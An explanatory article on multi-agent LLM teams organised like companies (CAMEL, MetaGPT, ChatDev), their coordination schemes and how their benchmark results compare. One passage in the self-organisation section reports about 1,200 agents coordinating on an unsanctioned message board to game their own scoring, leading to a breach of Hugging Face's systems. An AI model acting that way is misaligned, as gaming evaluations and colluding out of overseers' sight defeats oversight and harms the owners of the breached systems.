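# Language-model teams organised like companies: assigned roles, standard procedures and self-organised coordination

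## What does it mean to organise language models like a company?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text so far. Since 2023, researchers and software firms have built teams of these models, many of them modelled on human organisations. Designers give several copies of a model job titles such as analyst, programmer or tester, and the copies pass work to one another until they have produced a program, a report or a plan. Some designers write the whole procedure beforehand, while others give the copies a shared place to exchange messages and let them decide who does what.

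The basic unit of such a team is the agent, a language model run in a loop with instructions, a memory and usually tools, so that it can act over many steps. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (He, Treude and Lo, 2024) divides an agent into the model, an objective, a memory, perception, a range of actions, and a "rethink" step that evaluates each result before the next action. Many actions use tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance to run a program or search the web, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input.

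That text must fit within the model's context window, the largest number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it can take into account at once. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results all count towards this limit. A role is the part of the instructions that gives an agent a job, with its duties and limits. Assigning a role requires no retraining. The usual method is to write it into the prompt, as Tseng, Huang and colleagues explain in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024).

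### Why split work among copies of one model?

Copies of one model have the same knowledge, so a team of them cannot benefit from differences in education as a human team can. Any gain has to come from giving the copies different instructions, tools or material in their context windows, or from running them at the same time.

Limited context is one reason to divide a task. A tester needs the requirements and the code, but not the long discussion that led to them. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents that look up documents before answering, lists the lighter load on each agent as a strength of specialisation. Dividing a task can also save time. In *Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a project in which separate agents can write the user interface, server and database in parallel once an analyst has defined how the parts connect.

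Designers also want one agent to check what another has written. An agent that reviews its own draft still has the reasoning behind any mistakes in its context. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, therefore had different agents write and criticise product reports, and gave the critic a tool that compares claims with the source data. The separation only helps if the checker is strict. *SoK* warns of reviewers that let false claims through and of whole teams that agree on a wrong premise.

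Coordination takes extra work because agents have to process what other agents write. A team's coordination overhead is the extra turns or tokens it uses compared with one agent on the same task.

### The first role-playing teams

*CAMEL*, a 2023 paper by Li, Hammoud and colleagues, aims to replace the person who normally steers a chatbot from one step to the next. A human supplies only a rough idea and two roles. In the paper's example, the idea is a stock-trading bot and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, first makes the idea concrete by specifying that the bot should monitor social media for comments about a stock and trade based on their tone. The trader, called the AI user, then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer, called the AI assistant, answers each with a solution. If *M*ₜ stands for all messages up to step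 *t*, the user *U* produces the next instruction *I*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ), and the assistant *A* produces the solution *S*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*M*ₜ, *I*ₜ₊₁). Both messages join the record and the cycle repeats.

Li and colleagues called their technique inception prompting. It uses three prompts, one for the task specifier and one for each of the two conversing agents. The designers do all their prompting at the start, and the agents then prompt each other. Much of the wording is meant to prevent failures that Li and colleagues had observed. The assistant sometimes began giving the orders, repeated an instruction instead of carrying it out, or promised work it never delivered. Some pairs exchanged thanks and goodbyes indefinitely. The prompts therefore forbid the agents to swap roles, require a specific solution in every reply, and give the user a fixed marker for declaring the task complete. The system also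 stops any conversation at 40 messages.

Dong and colleagues borrowed more from the workplace by following the waterfall model of software engineering, in which analysis, coding and testing come one after another and a fault sends the work back a stage. They used three ChatGPT agents: an analyst that breaks the requirement into subtasks and writes a plan, a coder that writes the program, and a tester that reports faults for the coder to repair. The agents exchange their outputs on a blackboard, a simple shared channel that several agents can read from and write to. Work ends when the tester finds nothing more to correct or after four rounds of interaction. The tester writes its report by reading the code, without running it, and in one example it caught a line that wrongly deleted repeated items from a list.

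Dong and colleagues tested what each role contributed by removing roles from the team (an ablation). They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and measured pass@1, the share of tasks whose tests the first submitted program passes. The coder alone reached 45.1%. Adding an analyst raised this to 54.9%, adding a tester raised it to 56.8%, and adding both raised it to 63.5%. Asking the model to keep improving its code did not help. In an easier version of the test, that method scored 55.5%, slightly below the 57.3% of a single attempt, while the full team reached 74.4%.

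The job titles mattered less than these figures suggest. On a set that left out four of the tasks, Dong and colleagues' three stages scored 64.4% with role-playing in the instructions and 60.0% without it. Most of the improvement over a lone coder therefore came from planning and checking as separate steps.

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems organised as whole software companies, followed later in 2023. The analogy is still in use, and *OrgAgent* (2026) treats how a company's structure should govern work on a single task as an open question.

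### Five ways to coordinate

Dividing a job creates the extra work of fitting the pieces together. In *Structure in 5's*, the management scholar Henry Mintzberg (1980) reviewed the research on human organisations and found five basic mechanisms for coordinating divided work. Each has a counterpart in a team of agents that writes software.

| Mechanism | How it works among people | Example among agents |
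|---|---|---|
| Mutual adjustment | Individuals coordinate their own work by communicating informally | Two coders agree in a group chat which of them will change the login page |
| Direct supervision | One individual gives specific orders to others | A manager agent sends a module back to the coder with a list of faults |
| Standardised work | Rules prescribe how to do the work | Analysis, coding and testing always follow in that order |
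| Standardised outputs | Specifications prescribe the result | Each coder must deliver a function that accepts agreed inputs and passes agreed tests |
| Standardised skills | Individuals learn common skills, usually before starting the job | Every coder knows the conventions of Python from the model's training |

Copies of one model have standardised skills from the outset, so designers choose among the other four or mix them. Mintzberg's grouping usefully separates having a boss from having a rulebook. He calls structures that rely on standardisation bureaucratic and those that rely on direct supervision or mutual adjustment organic, so an organic team may have a forceful manager and hardly any written procedure. He argues that standardised work suits simple, stable environments and that mutual adjustment suits complex, changing ones.

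It is an open question how far such findings apply to agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that groups of agents face the same problems as firms, such as dividing work and maintaining routines, but lack the social ties that sustain human behaviour. For example, an employee who ignores a manager risks a reprimand or dismissal, whereas a worker agent in the experiment by Agachan and colleagues faced no penalty for doing so. Any obedience therefore came from the way models respond to instructions.

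### From fixed procedure to self-organisation

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written sequence of steps that specifies who does what, in which order, and what each step must deliver. A predefined protocol is any set of rules for dividing and passing on work that the designer fixes before the task begins, and an SOP is its most detailed form. Under emergent coordination, the agents instead decide how to divide the work among themselves during the task.

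Most systems lie somewhere between the two. Dong and colleagues' model team is close to the predefined end because its roles, their order and the stopping rule are all set before any work arrives. CAMEL fixes the roles and turn-taking, but the AI user makes up the plan during the conversation. In software engineering, He and colleagues found some systems with agent profiles written in advance and others in which a model generates the profiles. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) goes further and models the roles and communication pattern as part of a state that changes from one task to the next.

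Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attempt to game their own scoring, which led to a breach of Hugging Face's systems.

A team's designer usually shapes much of how it works, even when it has no manager. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Leaders Count on Self-Organisation?* makes this point about human firms. Employees at the games company Valve choose their own projects, but hiring practices and shared norms influence what everyone does, so the firm is decentralised but not purely self-organising. Similarly, someone has chosen the model for a team of agents, written the opening instructions and set up the communication channel. Asking which rules the designer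 fixed is therefore more informative than asking whether the team is "self-organised".

### Three choices that are easy to confuse

A company's organisation chart shows its staff, lines of communication and chain of command together. The designer of a team of agents can change who is on the team, who may talk to whom or who decides the division of labour without changing the other two.

A team's topology is the pattern of who can message whom. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes a simulated consultancy of managers, specialists and interns that email the agents on their contact lists. Varying how densely these lists connected the agents had little effect on the scores of the consultancy's proposals.

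Agachan and colleagues varied only the manager's authority. Two teams wrote reports on the same 43 laptops, using the same five roles, models and blackboard. In one team, the manager could reject work and force a revision, at most twice per report. In the other, the manager could only comment. The team whose manager could force revisions used 51.5% more tokens, and its reports scored lower on usefulness and clarity. Comparing two complete systems would not have shown whether the manager's authority caused these differences.

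A team's membership includes its agents' titles as well as their models, and a title may have no effect. In *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) moved the label "accountable" from a team's chair to its critic. Accuracy barely changed under voting and debate, which don't use the label. Under a method that has the accountable agent write the final answer, the score on a question-answering test rose from 0.34 to 0.42 because a different model now wrote the answer. Each run had only ten questions, but the score rose in all three repeats.

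### How researchers grade the output

Comparisons between teams are only as good as the measure behind them, and each of the common measures has a known weakness.

Pass@1 is objective and easy to compute, but it depends on the tests. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per task. When Dong and colleagues graded their team of models on an expanded version with over 100 additional tests per task, its score fell from 74.4% to 56.1%, so about a quarter of the programs that had counted as correct contained a fault. HumanEval has also become too easy to separate current systems. In small trials by Chen and colleagues, the best single model and every collaboration method they tried solved all ten sampled HumanEval tasks.

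For larger programs, which often come without tests, researchers may record executability, or whether the program runs. This catches missing files and crashes but doesn't show whether the program does what the customer wanted. For example, a game that opens but ignores the keyboard is still executable.

Human preference is a useful measure for work that has no single right answer. Li and colleagues collected 453 votes on 100 tasks. The CAMEL pair won 76.3% of the votes and a single reply from the same model won 10.4%; the rest were ties. The researchers did not ask people to judge code, which is hard to assess without running it. The comparison favoured the pair in two ways. GPT-4, a stronger model, had condensed the pair's conversation into a final answer, so voters were partly judging GPT-4's writing. The single-agent baseline, in which one agent does the whole task alone, had only one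 attempt and used far less computation than a long conversation.

A model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, is faster and cheaper than a panel of people. GPT-4 as judge also preferred the CAMEL pair, though it gave the single reply 23% of the wins, more than twice the share it got from human judges. Model judges can favour an answer for its length or style. Agachan and colleagues tried to limit such biases by using five judges and having each write an analysis before giving a score. Their finding on usefulness held when any one judge was removed, but the gap was small, at 4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale.

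Another problem is that most benchmarks provide a complete assignment with all the necessary information and authority, so they include little of the work that organisations exist to do. Barres and colleagues examined 522 prominent benchmarks for features such as scattered information, divided authority and activities that depend on one another, and found that only 118 were described as covering any of them.

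## How do MetaGPT and ChatDev turn a company into a program?

MetaGPT and ChatDev each take a short software request and pass it through a simulated company staffed by language-model agents. In both systems, ordinary program code carries out the company's procedure by determining when each agent runs, which instructions it gets and which earlier results it can read. MetaGPT (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organises the work around documents that every agent must deliver in a set format. ChatDev, described in *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023), organises it around conversations between two agents at a time.

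Both papers use the board game Gomoku as an example. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and the first to get five in a row wins. A Gomoku program needs a board, a way to detect a win, a display and perhaps a computer opponent. Different agents can write these parts, but the parts only work together if the agents agree on details such as how to number the rows.

### MetaGPT: a document at every step

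MetaGPT's company has five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance (QA) engineer. Each role has a profile with a name, a job description, a goal and constraints. Some also have tools, so the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. The agents work one after another, and each turns what it receives into something more detailed. MetaGPT's page on the Python Package Index, a public library of Python software, gives the idea as "Code = SOP(Team)", meaning that applying a standard operating procedure to a team produces a program.

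The table below follows a Gomoku request through the five roles. The last column gives invented examples of what each agent might write.

| Role | Receives | Delivers | Example for Gomoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | The user's request | Requirements document with goals, user stories, a look at competing products and a list of requirements | "As a player, I want to choose how strong the computer is" |
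| Architect | Requirements document | File list, data structures, interfaces and a diagram of which part calls which | A function that takes a row and a column and returns whether the move is legal |
| Project manager | System design | Task list, with one task for each code file | Write the board file, then the opponent file |
| Engineer | Task, design and requirements | Code | The finished board file |
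| QA engineer | Code | Unit tests and corrections | A test that five stones on a diagonal end the game |

A user story is a one-sentence wish written from a user's point of view. An interface specifies what information a function accepts and returns, so that an engineer can call the function without reading its code. A unit test is a short program that checks whether one part of the software behaves as it should.

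The first three agents make most of the decisions. The engineer starts with a list of files and the functions each must contain, and Hong and colleagues remark that it then needs only basic programming skills. Smaller decisions also leave less room for guessing, and Hong and colleagues argue that a model handles a narrow question, such as which software package to use, better than a vague request for a whole program.

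Hong and colleagues reproduce the documents from a project to build a tool that shows the colour values of any point on the screen. The product manager wrote three goals and three user stories, and criticised five rival products in a sentence each. The architect chose Tkinter, a standard Python library for windows and buttons, planned four files, and wrote in the section for unclear points that the requirement was clear.

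The example also shows that content can change between roles even when the documents are well formatted. The architect planned to read the colour of the pixel under the mouse pointer, but the one code file in the paper opens a standard colour-selection window instead. The QA engineer's test file uses the colour picker without importing it, because the line that should import it is only a comment. The mismatch is larger at the start, where the user asks for a drawing program but the requirements describe a colour meter. Hong and colleagues may have combined two projects in the example, since they also call the finished product a "Drawing App".

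Documents make up a good part of the output. When an early version of MetaGPT wrote a Gomoku game with a computer opponent, it produced 270 lines of documents and 215 lines of code. The agents used 24,799 input tokens and 5,734 output tokens.

### The message pool

The agents place their documents in a message pool, a shared channel that works like the blackboard in Dong and colleagues' three-agent team but adds a filter. The product manager can publish the requirements there once for any agent to retrieve, instead of sending them separately to the architect and the engineer or waiting for each to ask.

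MetaGPT uses a common software pattern called publish-subscribe to avoid sending agents irrelevant documents. Each agent registers for certain kinds of message and receives only those. For instance, the architect subscribes to requirements documents and has little use for test reports.

*Agent Communication*, part of the documentation from DeepWisdom, the Chinese company behind MetaGPT, explains how the code passes messages between agents. Every message has a label, `cause_by`, naming the action that produced it. Agents subscribe to these labels, and a component called the Environment delivers each message to the agents subscribed to its label, so the sender doesn't need to know who will read it. A designer could therefore add a security reviewer by subscribing it to the label for finished code, without rewriting the engineer agent.

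An example in the Chinese edition of DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication* uses two agents. The first watches for a user's request, splits it into ten subtasks and publishes each as a separate message. The second subscribes to that type of message, so it receives all ten.

An agent's subscriptions determine what it reads, but it starts work only once it has received everything its action depends on. At the start of the Gomoku project, the pool contains only the user's request, so only the product manager can act. The architect can start once the product manager has written the requirements document, the project manager can start once the architect has produced the design, and so on. These dependencies set the order of work, so no manager agent has to announce whose turn it is.

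The rule prevents an engineer from writing code before the design exists, but it doesn't check whether the design is good. If the product manager leaves out the computer opponent, the architect still has the document it was waiting for and starts work.

### Running the code to find mistakes

In the first versions of MetaGPT, agents checked code only by reading it, and they missed some mistakes. Hong and colleagues attribute this to hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. They then added executable feedback, a loop in which the engineer agent runs its code and uses the result to correct it.

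The engineer first writes the code from the requirements and the design, then writes unit tests and runs them. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code files, all stored in its memory, and tries again. The loop ends when the test passes or after three retries.

For Gomoku, a test might place five stones on a diagonal and check that the game declares a winner. If the program checks only rows and columns, the test fails and exposes a bug that the engineer could have missed when rereading its code. The improvement comes from running the program in the Python interpreter, whose report doesn't depend on a model's opinion.

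The engineer still writes the tests itself. If it wrongly treats four stones as a win, it can build the same mistake into both the game and the test, and the test will pass. The QA engineer later writes more tests, but it is normally another copy of the same model and may make the same mistake. Stopping after three retries limits the cost but may leave a known fault in the code.

### ChatDev: a company of two-person meetings

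ChatDev follows the waterfall model, like Dong and colleagues' team, but has more roles. The seven roles are chief executive officer (CEO), chief product officer (CPO), chief technology officer (CTO), programmer, art designer, code reviewer and tester. The first version of the system has four phases: designing, coding, testing and documenting. Each phase is divided into subtasks, and two agents work on each subtask. One agent, the instructor, says what to do, and the other, the assistant, proposes a solution.

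Qian and colleagues print long extracts from the conversations that produced a basic Gomoku game. The main meetings went as follows.

| Phase | Instructor and assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | CEO and CPO | The game will be a desktop application |
| Designing | CEO and CTO | The programming language will be Python |
| Coding | CTO and programmer | A first version of the code, with separate parts for the board, the rules and the display |
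| Coding | Art designer and programmer | Images for the board, the stones and the closing message |
| Testing | Reviewer and programmer | Code for two functions that the programmer had left empty |
| Testing | Tester and programmer | A repair for an error that stopped the program from starting |
| Documenting | CTO and programmer | A list of the software packages the game requires |
| Documenting | CEO and CPO | A user manual |

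Each meeting starts with inception prompting, as in CAMEL. The opening instructions tell the agents that once they agree, one of them must reply with a fixed marker followed by the decision. When the surrounding program finds the marker, it closes the conversation and records the decision.

In the first meeting, the CEO asked what kind of product to build and the CPO suggested a desktop application. The two then exchanged compliments, including "I'm glad we're aligned", before one of them closed the discussion. Qian and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes kept thanking each other after reaching a decision. Projects took 45.6 messages on average and 104 at most.

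Agents sometimes agree without using the marker, which leaves the program with no decision to record. ChatDev handles this with a step called self-reflection. It opens a new conversation in which a "pseudo self" gives the assistant the full record of the discussion and asks for the conclusion. ChatDev used this step when the CEO and CPO were brainstorming extra features for the Gomoku game. The CPO had proposed visual themes, player avatars and special moves. The summary listed all three but expanded the last to "Power-Ups and Special Moves".

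The testing phase has two parts. In the first, the reviewer reads the code without running it. For Gomoku, it noticed that the functions for finding a winner and detecting a full board were empty, and it explained how to search the rows, columns and diagonals for five matching stones. In the second, the tester works from what happens when the program runs. The game failed to start because the main file referred to a component it had not imported. The tester explained the error message, and the programmer fixed the code.

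### The chat chain in symbols

Qian and colleagues call the whole sequence of meetings a chat chain. The final version of their paper, published as *ChatDev* (2024), drops the documenting phase and sets out the procedure in formulas. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

*C* = ⟨*P*¹, *P*², …, *P*ⁿ⟩

*P*ⁱ = ⟨*T*¹, *T*², …, *T*ᵐ⟩

*T*ʲ = τ(*D*(*I*, *A*))

*D*(*I*, *A*) = ⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩, repeated

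The angle brackets mean an ordered list, so the chain *C* is a sequence of phases *P*, and each phase is a sequence of subtasks *T*. *D* is the dialogue between the instructor *I* and the assistant *A*. The straight arrow stands for an instruction and the wavy arrow for a reply. Instructions and replies alternate until the subtask ends. The function τ then extracts the solution, which may be one word, such as "Python", or a set of code files, from the dialogue.

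The formulas are simple because only two agents talk at a time. Nobody has to decide who speaks next, and each agent needs agreement from only one other. The designer chooses in advance which pair talks at each point in the chain.

A full record of every meeting would soon fill the context window, so ChatDev divides what the agents remember into two kinds of memory. Short-term memory is the complete conversation within the current phase. After *t* exchanges it contains

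*M*ₜ = ⟨(*I*₁, *A*₁), (*I*₂, *A*₂), …, (*I*ₜ, *A*ₜ)⟩

where *I*₁ is the first instruction, *A*₁ is the first reply, and so on. Both agents write their next messages from this record, as in CAMEL.

Long-term memory carries information from one phase to the next, but it contains only solutions. If *M*ⁱ is the complete conversation from phase *i*, the long-term memory after that phase is

*L*ⁱ = τ(*M*¹) ∪ τ(*M*²) ∪ … ∪ τ(*M*ⁱ)

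The symbol ∪ means that the system puts the extracted solutions together. The first instruction of the next phase combines *L*ⁱ with the instructor's opening prompt. A programmer therefore learns that the game will be a desktop application in Python, without reading the discussion behind those decisions.

The first version of ChatDev also passed on decisions in this way, and in the Gomoku extracts a detail seems to have been lost. The CTO recommended Python with Pygame, a library for writing games, and the CEO agreed, but the closing message contained only "Python". The programmer then wrote the game's display with Tkinter instead. The extracts leave out parts of the conversations, so the cause isn't certain, but a filter that passes on only the word "Python" would have this effect.

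The confusion also affected the documentation. The list of required packages includes both Pygame and Tkinter, and the manual tells users to install everything on it with pip, Python's installation tool. Tkinter normally comes with Python and isn't available through pip, so the command would fail. ChatDev writes the list after the testing phase, so no agent tries installing from it.

ChatDev keeps only the latest version of the code in the agents' memory. This prevents the programmer from copying an old mistake back into the program. It also saves considerable space, because the first version of the system changed the code about 13 times in an average project.

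### Asking before answering

Code written by a model often has gaps, such as empty functions or references to missing packages, which Qian and colleagues call code hallucinations. Vague instructions make them more likely. If a reviewer tells the programmer to "complete all unfinished functions", the programmer has to guess which functions are unfinished and may fill in some that are meant to stay empty.

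The 2023 version of ChatDev handled this with "thought instruction", in which the two agents briefly swap roles. In the Gomoku project, the programmer asked the reviewer to name the most important problem and explain how to fix it. The reviewer identified the two empty functions. The agents then returned to their usual roles, and the reviewer told the programmer to fix them.

The final version develops the idea into communicative dehallucination, in which the assistant asks the instructor for details before giving its answer. An ordinary dialogue has the pattern

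⟨*I* → *A*, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩, repeated

Communicative dehallucination inserts a second dialogue into the first:

⟨*I* → *A*, ⟨*A* → *I*, *I* ⇝ *A*⟩ repeated, *A* ⇝ *I*⟩, repeated

The instructor gives an instruction, but the assistant now replies with a question. It might ask for the exact name of a missing package and the component it needs from it. The assistant changes the code only after the instructor has answered this and any further questions. Each exchange deals with one problem, so a program with several faults needs several rounds.

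The questions help most when the instructor has information that the assistant lacks. A tester with an error message in its context can tell the programmer which line failed. A reviewer normally runs on the same model as the programmer and has only the code, which the programmer can also read. Its answer may still help by directing the programmer's attention to one function, but a mistaken answer will sound just as specific as a correct one.

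In the final version of ChatDev, a subtask ends after two revisions that leave the code unchanged or after ten rounds of conversation. Unchanged code suggests that the agents have no more corrections to offer, but it does not show that the program works. The ten-round limit keeps a pair of agents from making small improvements, or undoing each other's work, indefinitely.

The first version of ChatDev allowed up to five attempts to complete the code, up to five review conversations and up to five system tests. If the program still failed after the last test, ChatDev started development again. Projects went through an average of 1.4 development cycles.

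### Documents or dialogue?

Hong and colleagues compare free conversation between agents to the children's game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. To avoid this, they have the architect read the requirements document itself, and the engineer read both the requirements and the design. A fixed format has a place for each item the next agent needs, which makes omissions easier to notice. It also excludes small talk, such as their example of a product manager and an architect asking each other about lunch.

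Qian and colleagues are more concerned with decisions that nobody questions. They attribute code hallucinations to two causes, because a request for a whole program is too broad for a model to answer well and because a single model's choices go unchallenged. ChatDev addresses the first cause by dividing the work into subtasks, and the second by having agents work in conversation, so that another agent can object to each proposal.

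The difference matters most when an instruction is ambiguous. Suppose the user asks for Gomoku without saying whether six stones in a row also win, which varies between versions of the game. MetaGPT's architect can note the question in the section for unclear points, but the procedure has no step for the product manager to answer it, so the engineer is likely to pick a rule by default. ChatDev's programmer can ask, but only its partner in the current meeting. In the coding phase, that partner is the CTO or the art designer, and the CPO no longer takes part. Neither system's standard procedure includes asking the user.

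Since September 2023, a human has been able to take the reviewer's place in ChatDev and send comments to the programmer, according to the project history in OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0*, the code repository's front page. Hong and colleagues list the lack of convenient human control as a weakness of MetaGPT, because users found it hard to interrupt an agent or restart the process from a chosen point.

In Mintzberg's terms, MetaGPT combines standardised work with standardised outputs. ChatDev standardises the order of its meetings and lets each pair of agents coordinate by mutual adjustment within their instructions. Both systems also coordinate agents by controlling what each one remembers after its turn ends. This works differently among people, since an employee who attended the meeting about Pygame would probably have mentioned it later.

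### Why a shared channel doesn't make a team self-organised

In MetaGPT, the designer fixes the roles, the document formats, the subscriptions and the conditions for every action before the user types a request. The agents exchange messages through a pool that all of them can read, but they follow this predefined protocol rather than coordinating freely.

MetaGPT's architect can only produce a design, even for a request as simple as a game of noughts and crosses, where a human architect might skip the design and write the 50 lines of code at once. Similarly, the engineer cannot offer to write the requirements if the product manager's version is poor.

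During the task, the architect chooses how many files the program will have. The project manager makes each file a separate task, so this choice also sets the number of tasks. The agents therefore divide the code anew for each project without changing how the work is split between roles.

Hong and colleagues also experimented with letting agents learn from experience. Before a new project, each agent reviewed feedback from past projects and rewrote the constraints in its own prompt. This changed how an agent did its job, but not the formats in which the agents communicated. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the procedures of real software companies are often not fixed in this way and may change during a project.

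Coordination over the same pool would become emergent only if the designer removed the rules about who reads what and who acts when. An agent could then post that it was going to write the win detection, and another could respond by taking the display. The choice of channel is separate from the choice of protocol. ChatDev has no channel that the whole company shares, yet its pairs have some freedom to negotiate within each meeting.

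### What became of the two projects

By late 2026, both teams had moved on from the original simulated company, in different directions.

DeepWisdom turned MetaGPT into a commercial product called MGX, short for MetaGPT X, which launched in February 2025 and lets users build software by describing it in ordinary language. The company counted 500,000 registered users in the first month, according to The Star's *Ant-backed Chinese AI agent developer DeepWisdom aims to help solo entrepreneurs* (2026). On 13 January 2026, DeepWisdom released a new generation of the service, named Atoms. According to its website, Atoms is built on MetaGPT.

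Cheng reports in *From MetaGPT to Atoms* that the agents in DeepWisdom's product still take company roles, such as researcher, product manager and engineer, and follow structured workflows. Newer agents have jobs beyond programming, including one called Sarah that works on a website's visibility in search engines. DeepWisdom's researchers have also studied dynamic role assignment, in which roles are not fixed in advance.

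The open-source version has changed much less since the product appeared. In October 2026, the newest release on MetaGPT's package page was still 0.8.2, and the latest news item was the launch of MGX in February 2025. The page still presents the software company as the main example, but it also offers Data Interpreter, a single agent for data analysis that does not use the five-role procedure.

ChatDev 2.0, released on 7 January 2026, is a more general platform on which users set up their own teams of agents without writing code. They can draw a workflow on the screen or choose a ready-made one for tasks such as charting data, building 3D models or researching a topic. OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* describes the change as a move away from the "virtual software company paradigm".

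The original ChatDev system, with its CEO, CTO and other roles, is still available. OpenBMB, the organisation that hosts the code, keeps it in a separate branch of the repository for maintenance. The new platform also includes a version of it as a single configuration file, `ChatDev_v1.yaml`. The platform lists this file under game development, with a tank battle game as the suggested request.

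## How well did the first role-based companies work?

The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers each report that their own system clearly beat the other. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's programs an average of 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev's 2.25. In *ChatDev*, published the following year, ChatDev reached a quality score of 0.3953 and MetaGPT 0.1523, and people preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of direct comparisons. These scores come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, so they are a poor guide to what a team of current agents could do. The experiments are still useful because both groups removed roles to find out what the roles contributed.

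### Why each paper has a different winner

The two comparisons used different tasks, models and measures.

| | Test by MetaGPT's developers | Test by ChatDev's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Seven, from a set of 70 | From a set of 1,200 |
| Model | GPT-4 (for MetaGPT) | GPT-3.5 (for all systems) |
| Main measure | A person's grade from 1 to 4 | Three automatic scores multiplied together |
| MetaGPT's result | 3.75 | 0.1523 |
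| ChatDev's result | 2.25 | 0.3953 |

The seven tasks were five simple games, a program that displays Excel files and a small customer database. A grade of 1 meant the program failed, 2 that it ran, 3 that it mostly behaved as expected and 4 that it behaved perfectly. MetaGPT got a 4 on every task except Flappy Bird, where it got a 3. ChatDev's grades ranged from 1 for two of the games to 4 for the Excel program.

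These task grades average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev, slightly different from the main result, and Hong and colleagues don't explain the difference. Without executable feedback, the step in which the engineer runs its own code, MetaGPT averaged 3.36 in the wider test of all 70 tasks, lower than the 3.67 for the same version in the main comparison.

MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer human corrections than ChatDev's, an average of 0.83 against 2.5. They were longer, at 251 lines against 78, and took more tokens to generate, 31,255 against 19,292. Hong and colleagues measure productivity by tokens per line of code, and MetaGPT used fewer. This measure favours long programs, although a shorter program that does the same job is usually easier to maintain.

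ChatDev's developers built their own collection of 1,200 software requests, covering education, work, daily life, games and creative tools. A model wrote the requests based on examples from app stores, and people refined them. The developers then ran every system on GPT-3.5.

The change of model may explain part of the reversal. When Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT on five tasks with different models, it scored 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with Deepseek Coder, an open model for programming. The 2.4-point gap between the best and worst models is larger than the 1.5-point gap between MetaGPT and ChatDev in the main comparison. MetaGPT's agents must fill in long, structured documents, and a weaker model may do this less reliably.

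ChatDev had also changed between the two tests. Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with the 2023 version of ChatDev, whereas the 2024 paper tested a version whose agents ask for details before they answer. Each group also ran its rival's system itself, and developers usually know how to get better results from their own.

### Inside ChatDev's quality score

The quality score in *ChatDev* combines three measures, each between 0 and 1:

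- Completeness is the share of programs with no placeholders, such as a function that contains only a note to fill it in later.
- Executability is the share of programs that compile and run.
- Consistency is how close the code is in meaning to the user's request. A model converts both texts into lists of numbers, and a formula compares the lists.

Quality is the product of the three:

Quality = completeness × executability × consistency

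ChatDev: 0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953

MetaGPT: 0.4834 × 0.4145 × 0.7601 = 0.1523

ChatDev's overall score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, mostly because its executability figure is 2.1 times as high. The other two measures differ much less. The overall score multiplies the three measures, which makes the gap look larger than averaging them would. The plain averages are 0.75 for ChatDev and 0.55 for MetaGPT.

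A quality of 0.3953 therefore isn't the share of programs that were good, or even the share that were both complete and able to run, because the same programs may have failed on both counts. None of the three measures checks whether a program works as intended, so a Gomoku game that never declares a winner could score well on all of them.

Human judgements partly make up for this. People preferred ChatDev's program to MetaGPT's in 88.00% of comparisons and MetaGPT's in 7.92%, with the rest tied. With GPT-4 as the judge, ChatDev's lead was smaller, at 57.08% to 37.50%. The margins may differ because a program that fails to start is useless to a person trying it out, while a model reading the code may still rate it favourably.

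The same test, run on GPT-3.5, included GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. MetaGPT's quality score was only slightly higher than GPT-Engineer's (0.1523 against 0.1419), although MetaGPT used about four times as many tokens and took ten times as long. The other simulated company clearly outscored GPT-Engineer.

### MetaGPT on short programming tasks

Hong and colleagues also tested MetaGPT on two sets of short tasks that come with their own tests. Its pass@1 was 85.9% on HumanEval and 87.7% on MBPP, a collection of 427 Python exercises. They compared the HumanEval result with the 67% OpenAI had published for GPT-4, which suggests a gain of almost 19 percentage points.

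Their own reruns of plain GPT-4 make the gain look much smaller. Sending each task directly to the model gave an average of 72.4% over five runs. Adding a few lines of software to extract the code from the model's reply raised this to 81.2%. Telling the model to answer only in Python instead gave 80.0%. Evidently, the scoring software had counted many correct solutions as failures because of how GPT-4 presented them.

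MetaGPT scored 4.7 points higher than the 81.2% that plain GPT-4 scored when its code was properly extracted, and executable feedback accounts for 4.2 of those points. Without that feedback, the two scored about the same. Unless MetaGPT used a different version of GPT-4, dividing the work among roles made almost no difference on these tasks. That is plausible because each task asks for a single function, which leaves little for a product manager or an architect to decide.

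### What happened without some of the roles

Hong and colleagues ran MetaGPT with different combinations of its roles. The engineer alone scored 1.0 for executability, meaning its programs failed completely. The score rose to 2.0 when they added the product manager, 2.5 when they also added the architect, and 4.0 when they added the project manager. The number of human corrections fell from 10 to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39.

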